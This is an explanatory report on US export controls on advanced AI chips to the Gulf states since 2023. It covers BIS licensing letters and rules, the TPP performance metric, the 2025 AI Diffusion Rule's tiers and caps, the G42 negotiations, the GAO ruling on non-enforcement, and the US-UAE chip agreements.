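# US export controls on AI chips to the Gulf states since 2023

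## 2023 and 2024: how AI chips came to need a licence for the Gulf

The US government uses export controls to decide who in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may buy the most powerful American AI chips. Several of these countries, especially the UAE and Saudi Arabia, want to build very large data centres. Most of the chips for such centres come from Nvidia, and far fewer come from its rival AMD. Until mid-2023, both companies could sell their best AI chips to ordinary Gulf buyers without a US licence. The government then introduced licence requirements through private letters to the chipmakers that summer and a public rule in October. It set national caps in January 2025 and began licensing deal by deal in May 2025. In 2026, two rules exempted part of the UAE trade from licences and removed most of the text that had set the caps.

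US officials have worried mainly about China throughout. They fear diversion, meaning that Chinese buyers whom the United States has cut off will obtain chips sold to the Gulf or use them over the internet. Most of the argument about these controls is over how likely that is and what the United States loses by guarding against it.

### The law behind a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters can ship most American goods without a licence. If an item requires a licence for a particular destination or buyer, the exporter has to apply, explain who will use the item and for what, and hold the shipment until BIS approves it. A licence exception lets exporters ship a controlled item without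 applying, as long as they meet certain conditions.

The EAR also cover many goods that never pass through the United States. Factories in Taiwan use American technology to make nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. The foreign direct product rules therefore let BIS control these chips much as it controls exports from California, so exporters still need a licence to ship them directly from Taipei to Dubai.

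BIS uses country groups, which are lists in the EAR, to set out which destinations need a licence. Group A:5 contains close US allies. The D groups contain countries that concern US officials, sorted by reason: D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several groups, and China is in all three of these D groups. The six Gulf states are in D:4 but not in D:5.

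The first broad controls on AI chips, which BIS issued on 7 October 2022, covered China and Macau and did not use the D groups to set their scope. Saudi and Emirati companies could still buy the same chips freely. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described the controls' aim as holding back China's military modernisation and surveillance. It reasoned that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons and speed up military decisions.

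### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts chips by how fast they calculate. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which took its present form in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter adds this up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and training a neural network consists largely of these operations. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip scores differently at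 different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

The most important threshold is a TPP of 4,800. The A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's data sheet. That gives it a TPP of 624 × 8 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the threshold. Its 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second gives the same TPP (312 × 16).

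Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of 15,832, about 3.3 times the threshold. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the version in the university's own servers, but that figure is for calculations with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic. BIS does not count the shortcut. Without it the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (The page also lists 1,979 as the 16-bit speed with sparsity, and multiplying that figure by 16 would give double the correct TPP.) The slower plug-in card version is also far above the threshold, at 1,513 × 8 = 12,104.

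### The letters of summer 2023

The US government did not announce its first control on AI chips to the Gulf. Nvidia disclosed it on 28 August 2023, in a quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator. The government had told the company of an additional licensing requirement for a subset of A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East", which Nvidia did not name. Nvidia had received the notice during its second fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 July, so the control was at least four weeks old when the public learned of it.

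The EAR let BIS tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a given item, buyer or destination now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company from then on, and BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or change the regulations first. According to the law firm Venable (2024), each letter sets its own scope and review policy, which can range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial, and a recipient that ships without authorisation violates the EAR.

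Such letters can cover previously uncontrolled items, and BIS sometimes sends them before it issues a public rule. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS had sent letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before the October rule on China. A lawyer interviewed there called the method unfair, since one company may get a letter while its competitor keeps selling. In this case the competitor, AMD, apparently got one too. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral cited a person familiar with the matter who said that AMD's letter contained similar restrictions and had no material effect on its revenue.

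Nvidia also played down the financial effect. By its own breakdown, countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for 13.9 per cent of its $13.5 billion in sales that quarter. Sales to the whole Middle East therefore can't have exceeded about $1.9 billion, and were probably much lower.

A Commerce spokesperson then said the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", according to Nellis of Reuters, who added that neither company had said whether it had been refused a licence. The statement is consistent with the letters, because BIS can still approve sales that require a licence. It is hard for outsiders to find out how BIS decides the applications. When Fox Business asked about the filing for its article *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*, BIS replied that a federal statute restricts it from releasing information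 about specific licences, and that it could neither confirm nor deny action involving one company. The same restriction covers the licensing decisions of 2024.

### The October 2023 rule

A public rule soon extended the letters' requirements from two companies to everyone. BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023 and published it on 25 October, with most of it due to take effect on 17 November. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to five of its products, including the A100 and H100, according to a later quarterly report, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024).

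The rule divided controlled chips into two bands. The upper band covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with an advanced type of transistor. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 would have to fit that circuitry into about 270 square millimetres or less to reach the upper band. BIS added this test because a buyer could otherwise combine smaller data-centre chips, three at 1,600 for one at 4,800, to get the same computing power. The lower band covers chips that are slower or less dense but that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large models. Servers containing a controlled chip also need a licence.

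The lower band mattered little to Gulf buyers. A BIS licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, let exporters send these chips to countries in D:1 and D:4 without applying for a licence or notifying BIS beforehand, provided there was a written purchase order and no military user. Exports to China under the same exception required advance notice to BIS. In practice, the new burden in the Gulf fell on the strongest data-centre chips, which were the ones the region's planned data centres needed.

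The licence requirement now applied to every destination in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless it was also in A:5 or A:6, which list friendly states. The Gulf states were covered because they were in D:4. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to more countries to prevent diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. It cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and were operating data centres outside China that contained them. The list it chose, Country Group D:4, fits that purpose only roughly because it was created to address missile concerns. Using it put Kuwait and Oman under the same requirement as the UAE, although neither had comparable AI plans, and left out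 Singapore and Malaysia, two large centres of the electronics trade with close business links to China. BIS did not name any Gulf state in the passage explaining its reasons.

BIS also adopted a headquarters test. An exporter needs a licence to send the chips to any country, even a US ally, if it knows that the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese cloud company therefore can't avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

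BIS adopted a presumption of approval for licence applications to export to the Gulf states and other destinations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. It adopted a presumption of denial for D:5, which includes China, for Macau, and for any buyer that fails the headquarters test.

A company that wants a thousand H100s for a data centre in Dubai needs a licence whatever its nationality, because the requirement depends on the destination. An Emirati or American company can expect approval, but the local subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen should expect a refusal.

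Suppose the Emirati company gets its chips and rents computing time on them to the company in Shenzhen. The chips never leave Dubai and no Chinese company owns them, so a test based on the buyer's headquarters does not address this remote use. BIS knew of this gap, and in the same rule it asked cloud providers and others to comment on further regulation, including a duty to know their customers. Until such a regulation existed, the obvious tool for dealing with remote use was the conditions that BIS could attach to each licence.

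### Licensing in practice

Under the rules, a Gulf buyer without a Chinese parent started 2024 with a presumption that its licence would be approved, but this did not guarantee a quick decision or a licence without conditions. At the end of May 2024, press reports citing unnamed officials and others familiar with the matter described a slowdown in licences for large shipments of AI chips to the Middle East while the administration carried out a national security review of AI development in the region. BIS published no figures on applications, approvals or waiting times that would show how long the slowdown lasted or how many chips it held up.

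Nvidia, the main applicant, gave the most direct account on record in its November 2024 filing. It called the licensing process for D:1 and D:4 countries time-consuming and the resulting conditions "onerous", even for small systems that could not train the most advanced models. It also complained that the procedure was closed, lacked clear standards and offered no opportunity for review. Some conditions, it said, were meant to limit foreign firms' ability to build large clusters of chips and rent them out, which is the gap just described. Nvidia had an incentive to make the process sound bad, and companies write their lists of business risks to be exhaustive. Still, its complaint about delay agrees with press reports, and its complaint about conditions is specific enough to take seriously.

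The Gulf licensing question centred on G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had invested in Chinese technology firms and used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that the United States has restricted since 2019. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods and often cannot get one. The published case against G42 was based on business ties and included no documented transfer of controlled chips to China. G42 denied wrongdoing.

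G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. In early 2024 its investment arm sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42's commitments included removing Huawei equipment from its systems.

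This safeguard differed from the October rule. The rule's headquarters test had never applied to G42, whose parent is in Abu Dhabi, and BIS had no public standard for how much Chinese business was too much. Negotiation settled the question for G42, with an American company inside the business to monitor it. Press reports in December 2024 said the US had approved exports to a site in the UAE that Microsoft itself operated, with restrictions on who could use it. The larger licences to G42 came only after the change of policy in May 2025.

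### Diversion against delay

One reason to go slowly is that chips are hard to get back once exported. When a data centre in the Gulf holds tens of thousands of them, the US government depends on the operator's honesty and on its own ability to inspect. Evidence in the October rule shows that Chinese companies had sought computing power abroad, through purchases and remote access. G42, a leading Gulf buyer, had Chinese connections that could make such access easy. Neither fact shows that diversion through the Gulf had happened on a large scale. Supporters of the controls would answer that waiting for proof defeats the purpose, because the proof would arrive after the chips had been used.

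Critics reply that Gulf governments can afford to buy chips elsewhere, mostly from China and Huawei in particular, and that waiting many months for a licence encourages them to do so. If Chinese chips fill the Gulf's data centres, the United States loses both the sales and any say over what happens inside. Nvidia told investors that controls had already encouraged foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors, though it named no government or lost order. Its accounts show little damage, at least in the short run. Revenue in the quarter to 27 October 2024 was $35.1 billion, up from $18.1 billion a year earlier. In August 2023 the company had said that worldwide demand was so strong that further restrictions would have no immediate material effect, but it feared long-term harm to its competitive position.

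The strength of the critics' argument therefore depends on whether a rival has comparable chips and enough of them to export. G42's behaviour suggests that none did in 2023 and 2024. The company was well funded, but when it had to choose, it gave up its Chinese suppliers to keep its chance of getting American chips. This is fairly good evidence that the controls gave Washington leverage, although it comes from one company and could stop holding as Chinese chips improve. It is also a reason not to delay exports for the sake of delay, since a buyer that has met Washington's demands and still gets no chips has less reason to meet the next ones.

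BIS tried to relieve the pressure on 30 September 2024 by opening its validated end user programme to data centres. The existing programme let selected companies receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment. The entries BIS amended in October 2023 included those for a Chinese subsidiary of AMD and a Shanghai chipmaker. Data centre operators outside the D:5 countries could now apply once for approval, and US agencies would examine their physical and computer security, their customers and their links to countries of concern. Approved operators had to accept on-site reviews and file regular reports, and their suppliers could then ship to them without applying for a licence each time.

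Under the programme, a Gulf operator could avoid the licence queue if it let American inspectors in. BIS could focus its review on the company that would run the chips, where the risk of remote access lies, rather than on each shipment. Within four months, BIS had rebuilt the programme as part of the Diffusion Rule, which tied most approvals to limits on how much computing power each country could have.

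## January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and its limits for Gulf states

BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. "Diffusion" refers to the spread of AI chips and models around the world. Gulf buyers already needed a licence for the strongest chips under the October 2023 rule. The new rule added published limits on how much computing power each country and each company could have, and conditions buyers could accept to get more.

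The rule's design grew partly out of the G42 negotiations, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary published the day the rule was released. Those talks had taken months and frustrated most of the people involved. US officials thought repeating them country by country would be too slow, so they wanted a standard procedure.

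### A worldwide licence requirement and three tiers

The rule extended the licence requirement for the upper band of AI chips to every country. BIS eased the requirement by different amounts for different countries. Commentators call the resulting groups tiers 1, 2 and 3, while BIS defined them through lists in the EAR.

AGORA's unofficial copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists tier 1 as the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A licence exception let companies there buy any number of chips after signing a certification. It excluded any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside tier 1, so a Saudi company could not avoid its limits by building in France.

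Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Tier 2 covered all remaining countries. All six Gulf states were in Tier 2, as were India, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, which had been exempt from the 2023 requirement.

The rule also required a separate licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of the most advanced closed AI models, although no model at the time was large enough to need one.

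### Routes for a Gulf buyer

The easiest route for small orders was a licence exception called Low Processing Performance. It let each recipient receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. These chips did not count against any national limit. The recipient signed a statement, and the exporter sent it to BIS within 30 days of shipping. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

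A drafting problem made it unclear whether the small-order exception applied in the Gulf. The section that created the exception ruled out only Macau, group D:5 and companies headquartered there. But BIS also rewrote an older provision that lists the only exceptions allowed for these chips in D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and it left the small-order exception off that list. The Gulf states are in D:4, so on a literal reading they could not use it. The omission was probably a mistake. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described small orders as licence-free without mentioning this gap, and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted parts of the Middle East among the places that would benefit.

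A buyer that wanted more needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse further applications. CSIS put the price of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. The cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole and excluded chips exported before 2025 and chips below the upper band. Every tier 2 country had the same cap, so Bahrain could import as much as Saudi Arabia. Within a country, all buyers without special status shared the cap, and one big project could use it up.

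A government could raise its country's cap to up to double, or about 100,000 H100s, by giving assurances to the United States. The White House wanted such agreements to align the other country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries with the higher cap was empty.

Beyond the cap, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered validated end user status, now in two forms. A national validated end user could receive chips in one named country, up to a ceiling that rose over time and applied to each company separately. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these chips did not count against the country's cap.

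| Period | Ceiling per company in one country, in millions of TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April to June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
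| October to December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The ceilings are totals, so a company with 80,000 H100s in September 2025 could add 20,000 in October. They are round numbers of chips if one H100 counts as 15,825 TPP, slightly less than its actual 15,832, so BIS seems to have chosen the numbers of chips and then converted them to TPP.

An applicant's data centres needed security consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The applicant had to end its reliance on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, give BIS a list of its customers and report its stock of chips twice a year. It also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. The rule was inconsistent about what the applicant's government had to do. One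 paragraph made an agreement with the United States a condition of national status, while another provided only that Washington might seek assurances first.

Universal validated end user status was for companies headquartered in tier 1, chiefly the large American cloud providers. One approval covered all countries except Macau and those in group D:5. A company with this status could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power, measured in TPP, outside tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Chips under this status did not count against the host country's cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) therefore described partnership with a vetted cloud company as a way for tier 2 countries to get round the cap.

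### Building a data centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents

An Emirati company that wanted to build a data centre near Abu Dhabi with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (1,582.5 million TPP at BIS's apparent conversion rate) would need almost 59 years to do so through small orders alone. Ordinary licences would allow it about 50,000 chips, and only if nobody else in the UAE had used any of the national cap. If the UAE government obtained a doubled cap of 1,580 million TPP, the company could use the entire national allowance through 2027 and still be about 160 chips short. It could get those through a small order, but there would be nothing left for any other Emirati company that needed a licence.

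The practical route was national validated end user status. With it, the company could have installed 40,000 chips by March 2025 and all 100,000 by the end of that year, without using any of the national cap. That schedule is unrealistically fast, because the company would first have needed approval from US agencies and perhaps an agreement between the two governments. If approval had come in 2026, the ceiling would already have been above 100,000, so the vetting would have caused the delay.

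If an American cloud company with universal status built and owned the same data centre, it would not need BIS to approve the number of chips. However, the 100,000 H100 equivalents could make up at most 7 per cent of its worldwide total, so it would need about 1.43 million overall, with at least 714,000 of them in the United States. Any other chips it owned in the UAE would count towards the same 7 per cent. The White House expected this share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips for a typical company, which implies a worldwide total of nearly three million or more.

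A smaller American provider with 500,000 H100 equivalents could place only 35,000 in the UAE under universal status. It could instead apply for national status there, which was also open to companies from tier 1, and work within the table's ceilings. It could also seek ordinary licences, for which companies headquartered in tier 1 had a general presumption of approval. But BIS said in its published answers that any licensed chips counted against the host country's cap, and the rule's text did not make clear whether the presumption or the cap would prevail once the cap was reached.

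Both kinds of validated end user needed BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's weight threshold in a Gulf data centre, regardless of who owned it. Customers could still run such models, and the operator could adapt one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the computing used for the original training. So the UAE could have had a very large data centre under the rule, but training the most advanced closed models in it would have needed separate American approval.

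### The aims of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the White House wanted to prevent diversion to China, keep the most powerful computing in the United States and allied countries, and make foreign operators adopt American security standards in return for chips. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models, besides their military uses, could support cyberattacks and help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction. It also expected the models to bring large economic and social benefits if trusted operators ran them securely.

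The risk of diversion explains the worldwide licence requirement better than the limits on the Gulf. The 2023 requirement had left out Singapore and Malaysia, so a Chinese buyer could still get chips through a shell company in either country. The AI developer Anthropic defended the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), citing a case in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The comment did not describe a comparable case in the Gulf, where BIS could already examine each large shipment.

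The caps on Gulf states make more sense as a way to keep frontier computing out of the region. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this argument openly in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), which recommended keeping "cap-like restrictions" on countries that could leapfrog the American lead in AI and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic worried that some governments would offer American companies so much money and energy to build abroad that, without controls, AI data centres would leave the United States, as solar panel and battery production had. It added that chips and power equipment were too scarce to build at full scale both at home and overseas. Anthropic had a stake in the issue, since it needs a great deal of computing power and had complained of short supply.

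### Objections from companies and tier 2 governments

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against the rule before its release, according to Fortune (2025). Their main shared objection was that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, as critics had already argued about the licence delays. Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a post about a draft of the rule, that BIS had shrunk the world chip market for American companies by 80 per cent and handed it to China.

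CSIS analysts, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than 75 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity was in tier 1 countries, where the AI Diffusion Rule set no ceiling on sales. Buyers elsewhere could still get chips, within caps. A Carnegie Endowment commentary reported the administration's view that there was no evidence China could export large numbers of AI chips soon. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in and stockpiling Western ones because they could not get enough at home. The caps ran until the end of 2027, so BIS was relying on the Chinese shortage lasting nearly three years.

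Microsoft made a narrower, better-aimed objection. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, it asked the new administration to keep the security standards for data centres and drop the numerical caps. It listed the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the friendly countries whose customers now doubted that they could buy enough computing power in future, and warned that China could repeat its rapid rise in 5G telecoms equipment. If diversion were the only concern, Microsoft would have a strong case, because inspections and customer checks address diversion directly, while a cap only leaves fewer chips to divert. Defenders of the caps had the other aim in mind, which was to keep computing power in the United States and its close allies. Even perfect security at a data centre in Abu Dhabi would not serve that aim. The choice between caps and standards therefore depends largely on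 whether one thinks computing power in a friendly Gulf state is itself a risk to the United States.

The caps would also have restricted Microsoft less than a Gulf company, because universal status would have let it build without being subject to them. Microsoft said that more than half of the $80 billion it planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year would be spent in the United States. The 7 per cent limit could still have restricted it in a country where it wanted to expand quickly.

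Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, attacked the whole rule, calling it a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, drafted in secret. He said it would do nothing for security and would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The complaint about gaming is weak, because another licence exception let exporters ship controlled chips to all tier 2 countries if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. His complaint about secrecy is fairer. The White House said it had consulted companies, members of Congress and foreign governments for ten months, but BIS published the rule in a form that took legal effect before public comment, though it accepted comments until 15 May 2025.

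Oracle also objected to the security requirements. Glueck argued that thousands of commercial data centres outside the United States did not meet FedRAMP High and had no reason to, and that the government should regulate only the huge sites capable of training frontier models, which use too much power to hide. BIS had already tried to spare smaller users through the small-order exception. Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the exception's threshold of 1,700 H100s, which cost about $40 million, because a smuggler could spread purchases across several companies. Oracle's plan would not have addressed that kind of smuggling, although its point about the cost of retrofitting ordinary data centres remains valid. Microsoft wanted to keep the security requirements, even though it would have had to meet them too.

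Governments in tier 2 objected to their rank as well as to the chip limits. Microsoft reported that Poland's leaders were asking why the United States had put them in tier 2, where 19 of NATO's 32 members were placed. Rhodium Group noted that the rule had no procedure for moving up to tier 1, so even a country that adopted American export controls in full could at most get a larger cap. Defenders of the rule replied that few tier 2 countries planned data centres large enough for the limits to matter. CSIS found this unpersuasive because forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. It expected some governments to respond by building AI systems that depended less on the United States. Anthropic, which supported the rule, suggested letting countries with strong security and export controls change tiers.

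The defenders' reply doesn't apply to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which were among the few countries planning on such a scale. But the UAE was unusually well placed to use the rule. CSIS thought it would welcome clearer procedures after the long G42 talks and could probably obtain national validated end user status for its companies. For G42, a ceiling of 320,000 H100 equivalents with published conditions might have been better than a presumption of approval that had led to months of waiting. A Gulf company with less support in Washington, or with Huawei equipment it did not want to remove, would have had to share a national limit of 50,000 chips with other buyers.

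### When the rule applied

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it in the Federal Register two days later. Companies could use the new exceptions and apply for validated end user status straight away, and BIS counted licensed chips towards the national caps from 1 January. Exporters did not have to comply with the new restrictions until 15 May 2025. Validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the most expensive security requirements, including those based on FedRAMP High. The new administration had four months before the May deadline to decide what to do with the rule, and in May BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

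## May 2025 to mid-2026: the rule set aside and chips licensed deal by deal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It promised one regulation to repeal the rule formally and another to replace it, but gave no date for either.

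President Trump began a tour of the Gulf the same day. Gulf governments no longer faced a published limit on their chips, but their companies still needed licences, and the press release set no new standard for granting them.

### What stayed in force

A press release can't amend a regulation, so the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS chose which parts to enforce. According to its July 2026 notice in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforced the licence requirement for the strongest chips only when they were going to destinations covered by the October 2023 rule, which still included all six Gulf states, or to buyers that failed that rule's headquarters test.

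The Diffusion Rule had put the 2023 license requirements for these chips and its new worldwide requirement in a single paragraph. This left BIS in the legally awkward position of enforcing that paragraph for a buyer in Kuwait but not for one in Poland.

Exporters began to ask whether the headquarters test still applied after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country outside the D groups could buy the chips freely. BIS confirmed that the test still applied in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026. It reasoned that the test dated from November 2023, so the decision had never covered it. BIS allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

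According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department itself created a loophole in May 2025 through which Chinese companies could buy chips, and left it open for a year. It is unclear how many chips they bought this way. The loophole mattered little in the Gulf, where a Chinese subsidiary in Dubai, for example, needed a licence anyway because of its location.

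BIS was slow to carry out the promised repeal of the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described that final rule as rescinding only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported.

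### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Commerce had not done this. Once Congress receives a rule, it has 60 days to strike it down using a special procedure.

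In its defence, Commerce told GAO that the press release only began a process that would end in a formal repeal, so the release was not the kind of "final" action a federal appeals court requires before reviewing an agency's decision. Commerce also argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared its policy to two earlier ones that GAO had not treated as rules needing submission: a Justice Department order to prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally, and the end of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico while their cases were pending.

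GAO rejected both defences on 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It replied that the court's test determines when someone may sue an agency, not what Congress may review. The instruction to staff was also definite, with no draft or request for comment attached. In the immigration cases, the legal position of the people affected had not changed, whereas Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting duties for a whole industry. Commerce had also told GAO that its policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made the policy hard to present as purely internal. GAO did agree with Commerce that Congress could not review the planned repeal, because it was not yet final.

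GAO has the better argument on discretion. Choosing which violations to pursue first is ordinary enforcement, but telling every exporter in advance that a rule will have no effect comes close to repealing it. Still, the decision changed little in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. Another law firm, Pillsbury, concluded that companies would have to judge the legal risk for themselves. That risk was greatest for exporters that had shipped without a licence because of the press release. Companies shipping to Riyadh or Abu Dhabi under a BIS licence had the government's permission.

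BIS issued its guidance on the headquarters test 19 days after the decision. It said exporters' questions had prompted the guidance, and it did not restore the parts of the Diffusion Rule it had set aside.

### The agreements of May 2025

With the caps out of use, Gulf states had to negotiate how much computing power they could buy. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and chair of G42, had already visited Washington in March 2025 to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips. During that trip, the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure.

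The US and UAE governments announced a framework during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in mid-May. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) called it the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". Its centrepiece was a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the 10-square-mile site and operate it with American companies. The Commerce Department's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, described it as the largest AI campus outside the United States. The computing power was for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, which would have to check who their customers were.

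According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised in return to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion.

The number of chips comes only from unnamed sources. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) described a draft under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. A working group would decide later what counted as an advanced chip and what security the sites needed. A later Reuters report on KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with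 US after past curbs over China*, noted that the official American statements did not mention the extra chips. At one point before Trump's trip, the American plan had been to approve only about 100,000 chips a year, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it. The comparison holds if G42 had become a national validated end user, since its ceiling in 2027 would have been 320,000 H100 equivalents. At 100,000 chips a year for three years, G42 would receive 300,000 chips, so the reporters' sources were counting each new chip as 3.3 to 5 H100s.

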